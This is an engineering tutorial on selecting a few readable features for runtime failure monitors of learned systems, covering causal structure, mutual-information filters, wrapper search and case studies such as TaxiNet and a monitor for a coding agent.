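# Choosing features for interpretable monitors of learned systems

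## What a monitor is and why its features matter

A monitor is a small program that runs alongside a learned system and raises an alarm when that system is failing or about to fail. The learned system might be a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, or a language model that edits code for hundreds of steps without human oversight. The monitor is a separate classifier that takes in some signals and outputs yes or no. Depending on the application, after a yes, a pilot takes over, the software discards the image, or an operator stops the run before it uses more computing time.

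A monitor for a perception system cannot check outputs against the right answer while the system is running. As Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a moving car has no record of whether a pedestrian is really in the road. The monitor therefore has to detect errors indirectly, for instance by comparing two kinds of sensor, checking an output against physics or the previous frame, or examining the network's internal numbers. The network's own confidence is an unreliable guide to whether it is right. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability of 0.95 or more.

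A monitor predicts a target, Y, which is usually whether a defined failure occurs. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, monitors instead predict whether an autonomous system is about to leave the conditions under which its learned parts are safe to use. A candidate feature is any signal the monitor could read at run time. Some are very simple. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one monitor for a runway detector from four numbers per image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Other systems offer thousands of candidates, and the problem is to pick a few so that a classifier simple enough for a person to read still catches the failures.

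### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers so that a reader can check every claim by hand. A perception system processes camera frames and sometimes fails. Glare makes failure more likely and also tends to raise a brightness reading. Two estimators, separate routines that compute the same quantity, often disagree when the system fails. They also disagree when a sensor develops a fault unrelated to glare or the failure.

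| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | glare | none | 0.2 |
| Y | the system fails | G | 0.4 with glare, 0.05 without |
| B | the brightness reading is high | G | 0.9 with glare, 0.1 without |
| S | sensor fault | none | 0.1 |
| D | the two estimators disagree | Y and S | 0.02 with neither, 0.8 with failure only, 0.7 with fault only, 0.95 with both |

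The overall failure rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12.

The third column amounts to a causal graph, a diagram with one point per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Its four arrows are G → Y, G → B, Y → D and S → D. G is a parent of Y, D is a child of Y, and S is a spouse of Y because it is the other parent of D. No arrow runs from B to Y, so forcing the brightness reading down would not change the failure rate, but a hood that kept glare off the lens would lower it. The monitor in this example is allowed to read G, B, D and S, though a real system might have no direct way to measure G or S.

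### Counting alarms

The simplest possible monitor raises an alarm whenever the estimators disagree. Out of 1,000 frames, about 120 are failures and 880 are normal, and the monitor flags 98 of the failures and 77 of the normal frames. It therefore catches 82% of failures (its recall) and flags 9% of normal frames (its false-alarm rate). Only 56% of its alarms are correct (its precision), because normal frames are so much more common that 9% of them is nearly as many frames as 82% of the failures.

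Many monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), the score measures how far a robot's run has departed from successful ones, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score first exceeds the threshold. Lowering a threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half, so random scoring gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. In the example, D alone has an AUC of 0.86 and B alone 0.71. AUC does not account for how rare failures are, so a monitor with a high AUC can still have very low precision.

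The runway experiment shows why these numbers belong together. The detector was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. Converted to rates, these results give the four-number appearance monitor a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. About 21% of its alarms were right, barely above the detector's 20% error rate, so on ordinary images an alarm carried almost no information. Adding a check on the aircraft's position and attitude and a third monitor on the detector's internal values raised recall to 48%, but the combination also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. None of these measures accounts for how severe a failure is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) objects that recall and precision treat every error as equally hazardous.

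### When one feature makes another useless, or useful

In the glare example the system fails in 29% of frames with a high brightness reading and in 6% of the others. B looks like a good feature. But split the frames by glare first. With glare the failure rate is 40% whatever the brightness reading, and without glare it is 5% whatever the brightness reading. X is conditionally independent of Y given Z when X tells nothing more about Y once Z is known:

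$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

Here brightness B is conditionally independent of Y given glare G. Adding brightness helps a monitor a good deal, but only if the monitor cannot read glare.

The sensor fault shows the opposite pattern. Alone it is worthless, since the failure rate is 12% with or without a fault. Among frames where the estimators disagree, 56% are failures, but the rate is 85% when there is no sensor fault and 16% when there is one, because the fault already accounts for the disagreement. Anyone who screened features one at a time would have discarded the sensor fault.

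Both results follow from the shape of the graph. In a chain (G → Y → D) or a fork (B ← G → Y), the two ends carry information about each other until the middle variable is known. In a collider (Y → D ← S), the ends are independent until the middle variable, or something downstream of it, is known. The rule for tracing these dependences through a whole graph is called d-separation. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) states the two assumptions that connect d-separation to data. The causal Markov condition says that every variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Faithfulness says that the data contain no conditional independences except those the graph implies. A Markov boundary of Y, which *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) calls a Markov blanket, is a minimal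 set of features such that, once they are known, the other features add no information about Y.

### Three classifiers a person can read

A short decision tree is a branching sequence of tests. In the example, the tree raises no alarm if the estimators agree. If they disagree, it tests for a sensor fault and raises an alarm only when there is none. In 1,000 frames, it raises about 102 alarms, 86 of them correct, and misses 34 failures. A reader can follow any frame down its branch to see which tests determined the result, and can also see that the tree never tests for glare.

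A rule list is a series of if-then rules followed by a default. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that the classifier uses the first rule that applies, and that rule lists can express more than decision trees of the same size. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) gives a complete list for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everyone else. The list shows the reason for each prediction, and an inspector would want to know that the first rule uses only age and sex. The third rule can't be understood by itself, because each rule covers only the cases that no earlier rule matched.

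For the glare example, a rule list might be: if the estimators disagree and there is no fault, alarm; otherwise, if they disagree and there is glare, alarm; otherwise, no alarm. With the extra rule, the list catches about eight more failures per 1,000 frames than the tree does, but it also raises about eight more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed failure does, and people can at least debate it because the rule is written out.

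A sparse linear score adds up points for a few features and ignores the rest. For example, a score could give 3 points for disagreement, 1 for glare and −2 for a sensor fault, and raise an alarm at 2 or more. This score makes the same decisions as the rule list on every frame. A reader can check the sign of each weight against what an engineer would expect, and can see how close a frame came to the threshold. Interactions between features are harder to see, because the fault takes off two points every time, even though in the example it hardly matters unless the estimators disagree.

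### Signals from inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a simple function, which often replaces negative values with zero. The result is called an activation. One input can produce thousands of activations, and a monitor with access to the network could read them all. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that reduces each neuron in a layer to on or off, stores every on/off pattern that occurs in the data set, and raises an alarm when a pattern is not in the store. This can work as a detector, but a person learns very little about what went wrong from an unfamiliar string of ones and zeros.

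A probe is a simple classifier that an engineer trains on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a sentence is about medicine or whether the answer the model is writing is wrong. It is usually a linear score, $w \cdot x + b$, where x is the list of activations and the weights w are learned from labelled examples. Such a simple classifier can work because language models represent a good deal of information in an accessible form. For example, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites work that recovers a word's part of speech from its activations by a linear transformation. A dense probe puts a weight on every activation. A k-sparse probe uses only k features, which may make it less accurate. A small k does not by itself make a probe readable. A rule such as "neuron 2,113 is high" is short but opaque, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated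 concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get better units. An SAE is a second network. It turns the activations x into a list z that can be much longer than x but has only a few nonzero entries for any one input, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from z. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest entries. Each entry of z is a latent, and the hope is that it stands for one concept. Peng and colleagues mention early latents that responded to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers. The names come from a further step, in which a language model compares texts that give a latent a high value with texts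 that give it a low one and proposes what the first group has in common. Researchers can test such a label by having a language model mark new texts for the concept and comparing the marks with the latent's values. It remains a hypothesis about the latent, and a monitor built on three latents is only as readable as its three labels are accurate.

### Why few features, and what can go wrong

The first reason is inspection. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a coding agent, a language model that repairs software by itself, and tested it on tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Their search started with 5,356 yes/no conditions on the run so far and kept ten, arranged in seven rules. One rule applies when the last 50 steps include at least eight repeated failed actions. The monitor stops a run once enough steps have met at least one rule. An engineer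 can read all seven rules in a few minutes and dispute any part of them. The monitor is a modest detector. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, so 91% of its stops were correct, compared with the 82% expected from stopping runs at random.

Fewer features also leave less to estimate. Three yes/no features make eight combinations, and in 1,000 frames of the glare example the rarest of them (glare and a sensor fault, but no disagreement) turns up about four times, which is far too few to learn a failure rate from. If we add the brightness reading, which contributes nothing once the monitor reads glare, the low-brightness cases of that combination turn up only once in 2,500 frames. A linear score is less affected because it needs only one weight per feature, but a search through thousands of candidate features will still find some that fit the training data by luck. Chen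 and colleagues' monitor stopped 1 of 34 successful runs in the data used for learning, compared with the 3 of 22 on new runs. Counts that small could differ by chance, though monitors usually do worse on new data.

Each feature also requires a sensor or a computation, and its value must be available early enough for the alarm to be useful. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that stale observations and computationally demanding monitors can delay detection.

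However, there is one serious risk, which is that a missing feature can hide a failure. A monitor that uses only brightness misses 44 of the 120 failures in 1,000 frames, and 36 of those 44 happen without any glare. More training data would not help. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup while every sensor is healthy, so a monitor of sensor health may not raise an alarm. When Dario and colleagues added medium-strength random noise to the runway detector's images, the detector failed on 60% of them, and the monitor that used only the detector's internal values caught about 6% of the failures. The appearance monitor caught them all, but only because it rejected every image.

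A monitor can also discard a difference that its features detect. Chen and colleagues describe two runs in which this happened. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit to a passage that was not in the file, and it failed. In the other, the agent changed a default file permission and would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped it. The monitor counts only whether a step met any rule, not which one. Each of the first 73 steps met at least one rule in both runs, so the monitor accumulated identical evidence and stopped both at step 73. No threshold on that evidence could have distinguished the runs by then, although the rules they met did differ. At step 73, only the failing run met a rule that looks for eight steps in a row with signs of difficulty, such as the word "stuck".

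## Define the failure to predict and the signals allowed

The glare example came with its target and four signals already chosen. On a real project, an engineer has to choose both, and no selection method can correct a bad choice, because every method takes the target and the candidate signals as given.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The paper defines failure by the aircraft's position rather than by the network's error on each image, because the aircraft may recover from a few bad estimates, while a long series of them can take it off the runway. To pass, the aircraft must come within 2.5 metres of the centreline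 in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the run.

### How far ahead to predict

An alarm that arrives with the failure leaves no time to act, so the label has to describe the near future. The prediction horizon is the gap between the monitor's last reading and the time the label describes. It usually depends on how long the fallback needs, for example to hand control to a human. For TaxiNet, the label skips five time steps and covers the next ten. The label is "safe" if the aircraft meets the requirement in at least eight of those ten steps, so a brief violation does not count as a failure.

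Small details of the label matter. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, trained monitors to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one. The label described the state exactly ten steps, or one second, after the last reading. The simulator let colliding cars pass through each other, so some readings taken during a collision got the label "safe" because the cars had separated a second later. Cluitmans fixed this by making the car stop on contact. A label that asked whether a collision occurs at any time within the next second would also have removed most of these cases.

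A longer horizon gives more time to respond but usually leaves less information to predict from. Suppose the alarm in the glare example must come before the failure. The disagreement between the estimators is an effect of the failure, so it comes too late. The sensor fault only helped to interpret the disagreement, so it is useless too, and glare is the only signal left. An alarm on every frame with glare catches 80 of the 120 failures in 1,000 frames and raises 120 false alarms, whereas disagreement caught 98 failures and raised 77 false alarms.

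Some methods leave these settings to the user. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* extrapolates a system's future states from its past ones, and the user decides how many of each to include.

### Where the labels come from

A simulator provides the aircraft's true position, so it can label thousands of runs with little effort, but only for conditions that someone thought to simulate. Human reviewers can label recordings when no formula captures the failure, but if they see the candidate signals while judging, their labels will partly copy those signals. A third source is the later outcome, such as whether the coding agent that Chen and colleagues monitored solved its task. The outcome is hard to dispute, but each run has only one, and it does not show at which step the run went wrong.

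When a monitor stops a run, it also prevents anyone from learning whether the run would have failed. Cluitmans had this problem even in simulation, because braking changed the sequence of random draws that generated the rest of the run. Cluitmans therefore could not replay the same run without the monitor or count false alarms directly.

The worst labels are those computed from a candidate feature. Suppose the engineers in the glare example have no record of true failures, so they label a frame as a failure whenever the two estimators disagree. Any reasonable selection method will keep disagreement and drop every other feature, because disagreement completely determines the label. The resulting monitor has perfect recall and precision on these labels, but against real failures its recall is still 82% and its precision 56%. Collecting more data labeled the same way will not reveal the difference.

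### Which signals exist at run time

TaxiNet's simulator records the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, which is also used to compute the labels. A monitor that used this distance would do very well in simulation but could not run on the aircraft. Only the network's estimate is available there, and it is least reliable in the cases that matter most.

Torfah and colleagues begin by removing every signal the system cannot observe during operation. They also advise against signals that are available but untrustworthy. For TaxiNet, they prefer the weather and the time of day to the camera images and the network's own output. They then allow computed signals, such as the recent change in the aircraft's heading, which can stand in for something no sensor measures directly.

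A signal recorded after the failure causes the same problem. A data table may list the weather and a log entry that the pilot took over in the same row. The log entry will predict failure almost perfectly, but it is always empty when the monitor has to make its prediction. The remedy is to record when each value became available and discard any that arrived after the monitor would have had to make its prediction.

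Access to the network's internals varies too. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four of the practitioners interviewed had no access to the learned model's inner states. This made it hard for them to work out how a fault inside the model would lead to a failure, which is how engineers normally decide what to monitor. Many automotive components also run on small embedded computers, which limits what a monitor can compute.

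### Learning the conditions for safe use

The operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component is the set of conditions under which it is safe to use. If engineers know these conditions, they can write them down. Cluitmans describes work that translates a written ODD into RTLola, a language for monitors that process a stream of readings. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for future air taxis in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Often, though, engineers know what the system must do but not under what conditions it will succeed. Torfah and Seshia instead learn the monitor from data in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*.

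Cluitmans restates the formal definition. Let σ be a sequence of observations, τ a full run of the system including everything the monitor cannot see, and d the prediction horizon. Then σ belongs to the ODD if

$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ with } \mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\sigma \text{ and every continuation } \tau' \text{ of } d \text{ steps, } \tau\tau' \text{ meets the requirement.}$$

This standard is very strict because the monitor should raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of the continuations end in a failure. In the glare example, every combination of the four signals sometimes accompanies a failure, so the ODD would be empty and the perfect monitor would always raise an alarm. In practice, the learner therefore looks for a monitor with few errors and penalizes missed failures more than false alarms.

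The procedure starts with a model of the environment, which for TaxiNet draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm, adds rain in a third of the runs, and places the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. A simulator runs each case, and a program checks the run against the requirement. The procedure then reduces each run to observable signals, cuts it into short windows and labels each window. Identical windows can get opposite labels. One option is to label such a window a failure if any copy of it was one, which would again flag everything in the glare example. Another option is to average the labels.

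A learner then fits a decision tree. Torfah and colleagues also considered exact learning, which searches for the simplest monitor that matches every label. They rejected it for this kind of data because simulated data are noisy and even a coarse division of TaxiNet's signals gives 6,144 possible combinations at each time step.

The next step is conformance testing, in which the candidate monitor runs on fresh simulations and a program compares its alarms with what happened. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives the number of runs needed. With 600 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most five percentage points above the measured one. Narrowing this to one point takes about 15,000 runs. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of run that the environment model generates. If the monitor makes too many errors, these counterexamples go into the training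 data and the learner fits a new tree, in a loop called counterexample-guided refinement.

The first TaxiNet monitor, which Torfah and colleagues learned from 500 simulations, read only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, because the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. Afternoon alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud. This pattern suggests a repair, since retraining the network on images with such shadows had removed the problem in earlier work.

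The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of skid marks hid the centreline. No tree could have learned to predict this from the first set of signals. The second monitor's inputs also included whether there were skid marks over the last ten steps, and it switched to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on them. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs but give no recall or false-alarm rate. A real aircraft would also need a map of skid marks or a way to detect them.

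### The method on a simulated road

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* also evaluates the approach on autonomous driving. Cluitmans gives detailed rates for a variation of it in which the monitored system was a simple lane-following program, not a neural network. The monitor read five signals over half a second: the distances from the car's front left and front right corners to a parked car, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. An alarm made the car brake. Each of 50 rounds of refinement added 2,000 simulated runs.

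In the first scenario, the monitor had a sixth signal, whether the two cars were in the same lane. Under that scenario's rules, the cars crashed if and only if they were. In the second scenario, the lanes no longer determined whether the cars crashed, and in the third, the car had to pull out from behind the parked one. The table gives shares of all runs.

| Scenario | Crashes without a monitor | Crashes with the final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
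|---|---|---|---|
| Lane decides the outcome | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary lane following | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out of a parking space | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The first row is perfect because the scenario was designed so that one signal fixed the outcome, and the tree only had to test that signal. The result confirms that the software works but is weak evidence about driving. The second row is more interesting because the monitor prevented most crashes, and the share of runs with an alarm stayed close to the share that would have crashed. At these rates, at least half of the runs with an alarm in the third scenario would have ended safely. All three rows come from the same cases that supplied the first training data, so new cases could well give worse results.

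During refinement in the third scenario, the alarm rate sometimes approached 100%. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting. The lack of a false-alarm count may have contributed, because the loop could detect crashes that the monitor had missed but could not reliably detect unnecessary stops.

The monitors were also hard to read, even with only five signals. The final trees had 213 nodes in the second scenario and 415 in the third, too many for Cluitmans to print. A tree tests one number at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a condition such as "close and approaching fast". The speed signals make such conditions easier to approximate, although they add almost no information because each speed is just the difference between two successive distances.

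### Several monitors at once

In 2023 Torfah and others trained ensembles of decision trees. According to Cluitmans, the final decision comes either from a majority vote or from a procedure that picks the action with the least risk. In theory, if each tree is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three trees is wrong 2.8% of the time, a vote of five 0.9%, and a vote of eleven 0.03%.

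In practice, trees that read the same signals do not make independent errors. If the list of signals leaves out skid marks, every tree will miss the same failures. An ensemble mainly protects against an unlucky training sample. A person can still read each tree, but has to read several to explain one alarm. An ensemble can also consist of controllers rather than monitors. Carlsson, Seshia and colleagues (2026) learn context-aware monitors for such ensembles, whereas traditional methods average the controllers' outputs or let them vote.

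### Formulas, activation patterns and hidden states

A decision tree over a window is only one way to use the past. A temporal-logic monitor checks a formula about the order and timing of events. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, in *Learning What to Monitor*, give the example of a program that hands out resources, where every grant must follow a request made between 2.1 and 7.4 time units earlier:

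$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{grant} \rightarrow \text{once}_{[2.1,\,7.4]}\ \text{request}\big).$$

A formula such as "whenever x is positive, y will eventually be negative" is useless for monitoring, because no finite number of observations can prove or disprove it. Brunello and colleagues restrict their learner to formulas that require a condition on the past to hold always or at least once, and prove that a monitor can check every such formula. They then use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies formulas and keeps the better ones, to search recorded failures for formulas that would have given an earlier warning. In their experiments on public datasets, the learned formulas helped to anticipate failures.

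An engineer can read such a formula directly and dispute any of its thresholds or time limits. However, the proof covers only whether the monitor can check the formula. Whether a violation of a learned formula precedes a failure is a statistical question, as it is for a tree.

Cheng and colleagues (2018) describe a monitor that stores on/off activation patterns and needs no failure labels. It detects novelty rather than failure, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls an unknown pattern only a possible sign of a wrong prediction. A network can be right on an unfamiliar pattern and wrong on a familiar one. Forty on/off neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so many harmless inputs may produce new ones. An inspector can see only which neurons differ from the nearest stored pattern.

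Other monitors estimate a state that they cannot read. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers an aircraft on its landing approach whose perception module gives uncertain readings of vehicles on the ground. The monitor raises an alarm on readings σ when

$$\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\mu(\sigma \mid \tau)\,r(\tau) > \lambda,$$

where p(τ) is the probability of a run, μ(σ | τ) the probability that this run produces those readings, r(τ) its risk and λ the threshold. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the readings turns it into the average risk given what the monitor has seen. Without that step, a rare reading would look safe merely because it is rare. Unlike the strict definition of an ODD, this one tolerates a small chance of failure.

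A hidden Markov model can compute such a risk. It assumes that the system moves between unobserved states, each of which produces readings with certain probabilities. In the earlier glare example, if the monitor reads only brightness, one high reading raises the probability of glare from 20% to 69% and the risk of failure from 12% to 29%. If glare persists into the next frame with a probability of 0.9 and appears in a clear frame with a probability of 0.025, a second high reading raises the probability of glare to 94% and the risk to 38%. A monitor that used only the current frame would still put the risk at 29%.

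These figures assume that the probabilities are known exactly. An interval hidden Markov model gives each probability a range. If the chance of a high reading without glare is between 0.05 and 0.3, instead of exactly 0.1, then the risk after one high reading is between 20% and 34%. With a threshold of 30%, a monitor that uses the exact probabilities raises no alarm, but a cautious monitor that uses the upper end of the risk range does. Torfah contrasts the two kinds of model, and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to learn robust ones.

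An engineer can inspect every probability in such a model and trace which reading raised the risk. This is easy when the states have names such as "glare". If the learning algorithm chose the states, the engineer may trace the risk to "state 7", and someone then has to look through the frames assigned to that state and work out what they have in common.

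## Choose features by predictive score or classifier size

Once an engineer has a labelled target and a list of allowed signals, they must decide which few signals to keep. One family of methods judges features by how well they predict the label or by how small a classifier they allow, without assuming anything about causes. Many of these methods come from fields with far more candidate features than most monitors have. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) mentions text processing and gene-expression analysis, where data sets have tens or hundreds of thousands of variables.

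A filter scores features with a statistic before anyone trains a classifier. A wrapper trains a classifier on each set of features it considers and scores the set by the classifier's performance. An embedded method selects features during training. The glare example can test all three because its probabilities are known exactly. The results below assume unlimited data, so any mistake comes from the method, not a small sample.

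### Scoring one feature at a time

The simplest filter ranks each feature by how much the failure rate changes when the feature is on. A more general score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019) gives the formula for discrete variables:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

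With logarithms to base 2, the score is measured in bits. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of Y, which is 0.53 bits for a failure rate of 12%. For continuous features, the sum becomes an integral over probability densities. Densities are hard to estimate, so engineers often discretise the features first.

| Feature | Failure rate, on / off | Information about Y | Information shared with D | Information about Y once D is known |
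|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (disagreement) | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.208 | – | – |
| G (glare) | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| B (brightness) | 0.29 / 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| S (sensor fault) | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.064 |

Both scores give the same ranking. An engineer who wants three features keeps D, G and B and drops S.

This is a serious mistake. Raising an alarm on D only when there is no sensor fault raises precision from 0.56 to 0.85 and lowers recall from 0.82 to 0.72. The other two features in the top three, G and B, are poor substitutes for the sensor-fault condition. Requiring both D and G gives a precision of 0.86 but a recall of only 0.54, and adding B changes neither figure.

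*Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) explains that ranking features by relevance ignores the relationships between them, so it tends to select redundant ones. That error is why B was selected. If a system logs five near-copies of its best signal, those copies can take the top five places in the ranking. Dropping S is a different error. S scores no better than a random number, so selecting more features would not fix it.

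### Redundancy penalties

Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which Hanchuan Peng and others proposed in 2005, subtracts a penalty for overlap. It adds features one at a time. If K is the set of features already kept, the next feature is the one with the highest value of

$$I(X;Y)-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{X_k\in K}I(X;X_k).$$

In the glare example, mRMR selects D first. Glare comes second, with a score of 0.106 − 0.045 = 0.061. In the third round, the score for brightness falls to −0.130, largely because brightness shares 0.358 bits with glare. The sensor fault scores higher, at −0.063, so mRMR selects it third, and the final set is D, G and S.

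That is a good set, but mRMR reached it by luck. A random bit unrelated to anything would have scored 0 and been chosen over the sensor fault. The formula penalises S for its connection with D, even though S is useful only because of that connection.

The same criterion can score a whole set at once. *Optimal Data Reduction under Information-Theoretic Criteria* (2025) writes it as the average relevance of the features minus their average redundancy, and maximises it over all sets between a minimum and a maximum size. This prevents an early choice from locking in a bad set, but the formula still counts every connection between two features as redundancy.

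Rare failures cause a further problem, because relevance can't exceed the entropy of Y but redundancy can. If one frame in 1,000 is a failure, the entropy of Y is about 0.011 bits, so even a perfect predictor has a relevance of only 0.011 bits. The 0.045 bits that glare and disagreement share in the example are about four times as large. On such data, mRMR mostly selects features that are unrelated to each other, whether or not they predict failure.

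Joint mutual information (JMI) repairs the treatment of S by adding a third term:

$$I(X;Y)-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{X_k\in K}\big[I(X;X_k)-I(X;X_k\mid Y)\big].$$

The new term is the information that two features share among frames with the same outcome. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) derives both criteria from one expansion with three terms. JMI keeps all three, and mRMR drops the last. According to the survey *Feature Selection* (2016), omitting that term does harm when features share more information given the label than they share overall. S and D do, sharing 0.190 bits given the outcome and 0.126 overall. Once D is selected, JMI therefore scores S at 0.064 and glare at 0.061, and it selects D, S and G in that order.

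JMI doesn't show when to stop selecting features, though. In the fourth round, brightness adds nothing but still scores 0.033, because JMI averages over pairs and only the pairing with glare shows that brightness is redundant. Conditional mutual information maximisation, another criterion in the survey, uses the smallest value instead of the average and correctly scores brightness at zero.

Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, unified nearly two decades of such criteria in one framework and concluded that JMI offers the best trade-off between accuracy, stability and flexibility on small samples. JMI is therefore a sensible default filter, though still an approximation. *Improving Mutual Information based Feature Selection by Boosting Unique Relevance* (2022) defines the goal as the smallest feature set with the maximum information about the label,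 and reports that every mutual-information method it studied fell short. Criteria that consider features only in pairs can also miss those that are informative only in larger combinations.

### Search with a classifier

A forward wrapper starts with no features. At each step, it trains a classifier after adding each remaining feature separately, then keeps the feature that helps most. Suppose it counts both kinds of error equally. In 1,000 frames of the glare example, a monitor that never raises an alarm makes 120 errors. Using D alone reduces this to 100, and no other single feature improves on 120. Next, adding S to D gives 49 errors, adding G gives 65 and adding B gives 74. The search keeps D and S, then stops because no third feature reduces the count.

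The search leaves out glare because the extra glare rule in the earlier rule list adds slightly more false alarms than detected failures. If a missed failure counts twice as much as a false alarm, that rule becomes worthwhile and the search adds glare. Wrappers are useful because they optimise whatever measure the engineer cares about. But they select features for one measure and one type of classifier, and those features may be wrong for another.

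This approach can take a lot of computing time. Chen and colleagues' monitor for coding agents keeps ten conditions from 5,356 candidates. A forward wrapper would need about 53,500 rounds of training to choose ten features from that many, and more with cross-validation, which repeats the training on different splits of the data. Trying every set of ten would take about 5 × 10³⁰ rounds. Tsamardinos, Borboudakis and colleagues note in *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) that the selection problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works in every case.

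Forward search can miss two features that help only together, because neither would be added on its own. It found S only because D was already in the set. Backward search starts with every feature and removes the least useful one at each step, so it evaluates S alongside D from the start. But it must first train a classifier on all the candidates, and with thousands of candidates and a few dozen failures, that classifier may be worthless.

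Tsamardinos and colleagues describe a standard procedure that combines the two directions and uses a statistical test in place of the error count:

1. For each feature outside the set, test whether it is independent of the target given the features already in the set.
2. Add the feature with the smallest p-value if that value is at or below a threshold such as 0.05. Repeat until no feature qualifies.
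3. For each feature in the set, run the same test given the other selected features.
4. Remove the feature with the largest p-value if that value is above the threshold. Repeat until every remaining feature passes.

For a yes/no target, the test can fit two logistic regressions, one with the new feature and one without, and compare twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. The comparison is accurate only for large samples. A plain logistic regression also detects only linear dependences unless it includes interaction terms or transformed features.

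The backward phase removes features that looked useful early on but have since become redundant. If the monitor had started with B because no one had yet logged glare, B would no longer pass the test once G was in the set.

A threshold of 0.05 is much too lenient for a long list of candidates. Among 5,000 useless features, about 250 will pass it by chance. Tsamardinos and colleagues mention two alternatives: information criteria, which add a fixed penalty for each extra parameter, and cross-validation.

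### The LASSO and decision trees

The LASSO is a linear model that selects features by penalising the size of its weights. In its original form it chooses an intercept $w_0$ and weights w to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-w_0-w\cdot x_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|,$$

where N is the number of examples. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty. For a yes/no target, engineers usually replace the squared error with the loss from logistic regression. A larger λ leaves fewer features, and cross-validation is a common way to set it.

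The penalty produces exact zeros because it rises at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero. A weight stays at zero unless moving it slightly would reduce the error by more than λ per unit of weight. This means a feature stays out of the model as long as its average product with the model's current errors is no larger than λ in absolute value. That average depends on the feature's units, so practitioners usually rescale all features to the same spread first.

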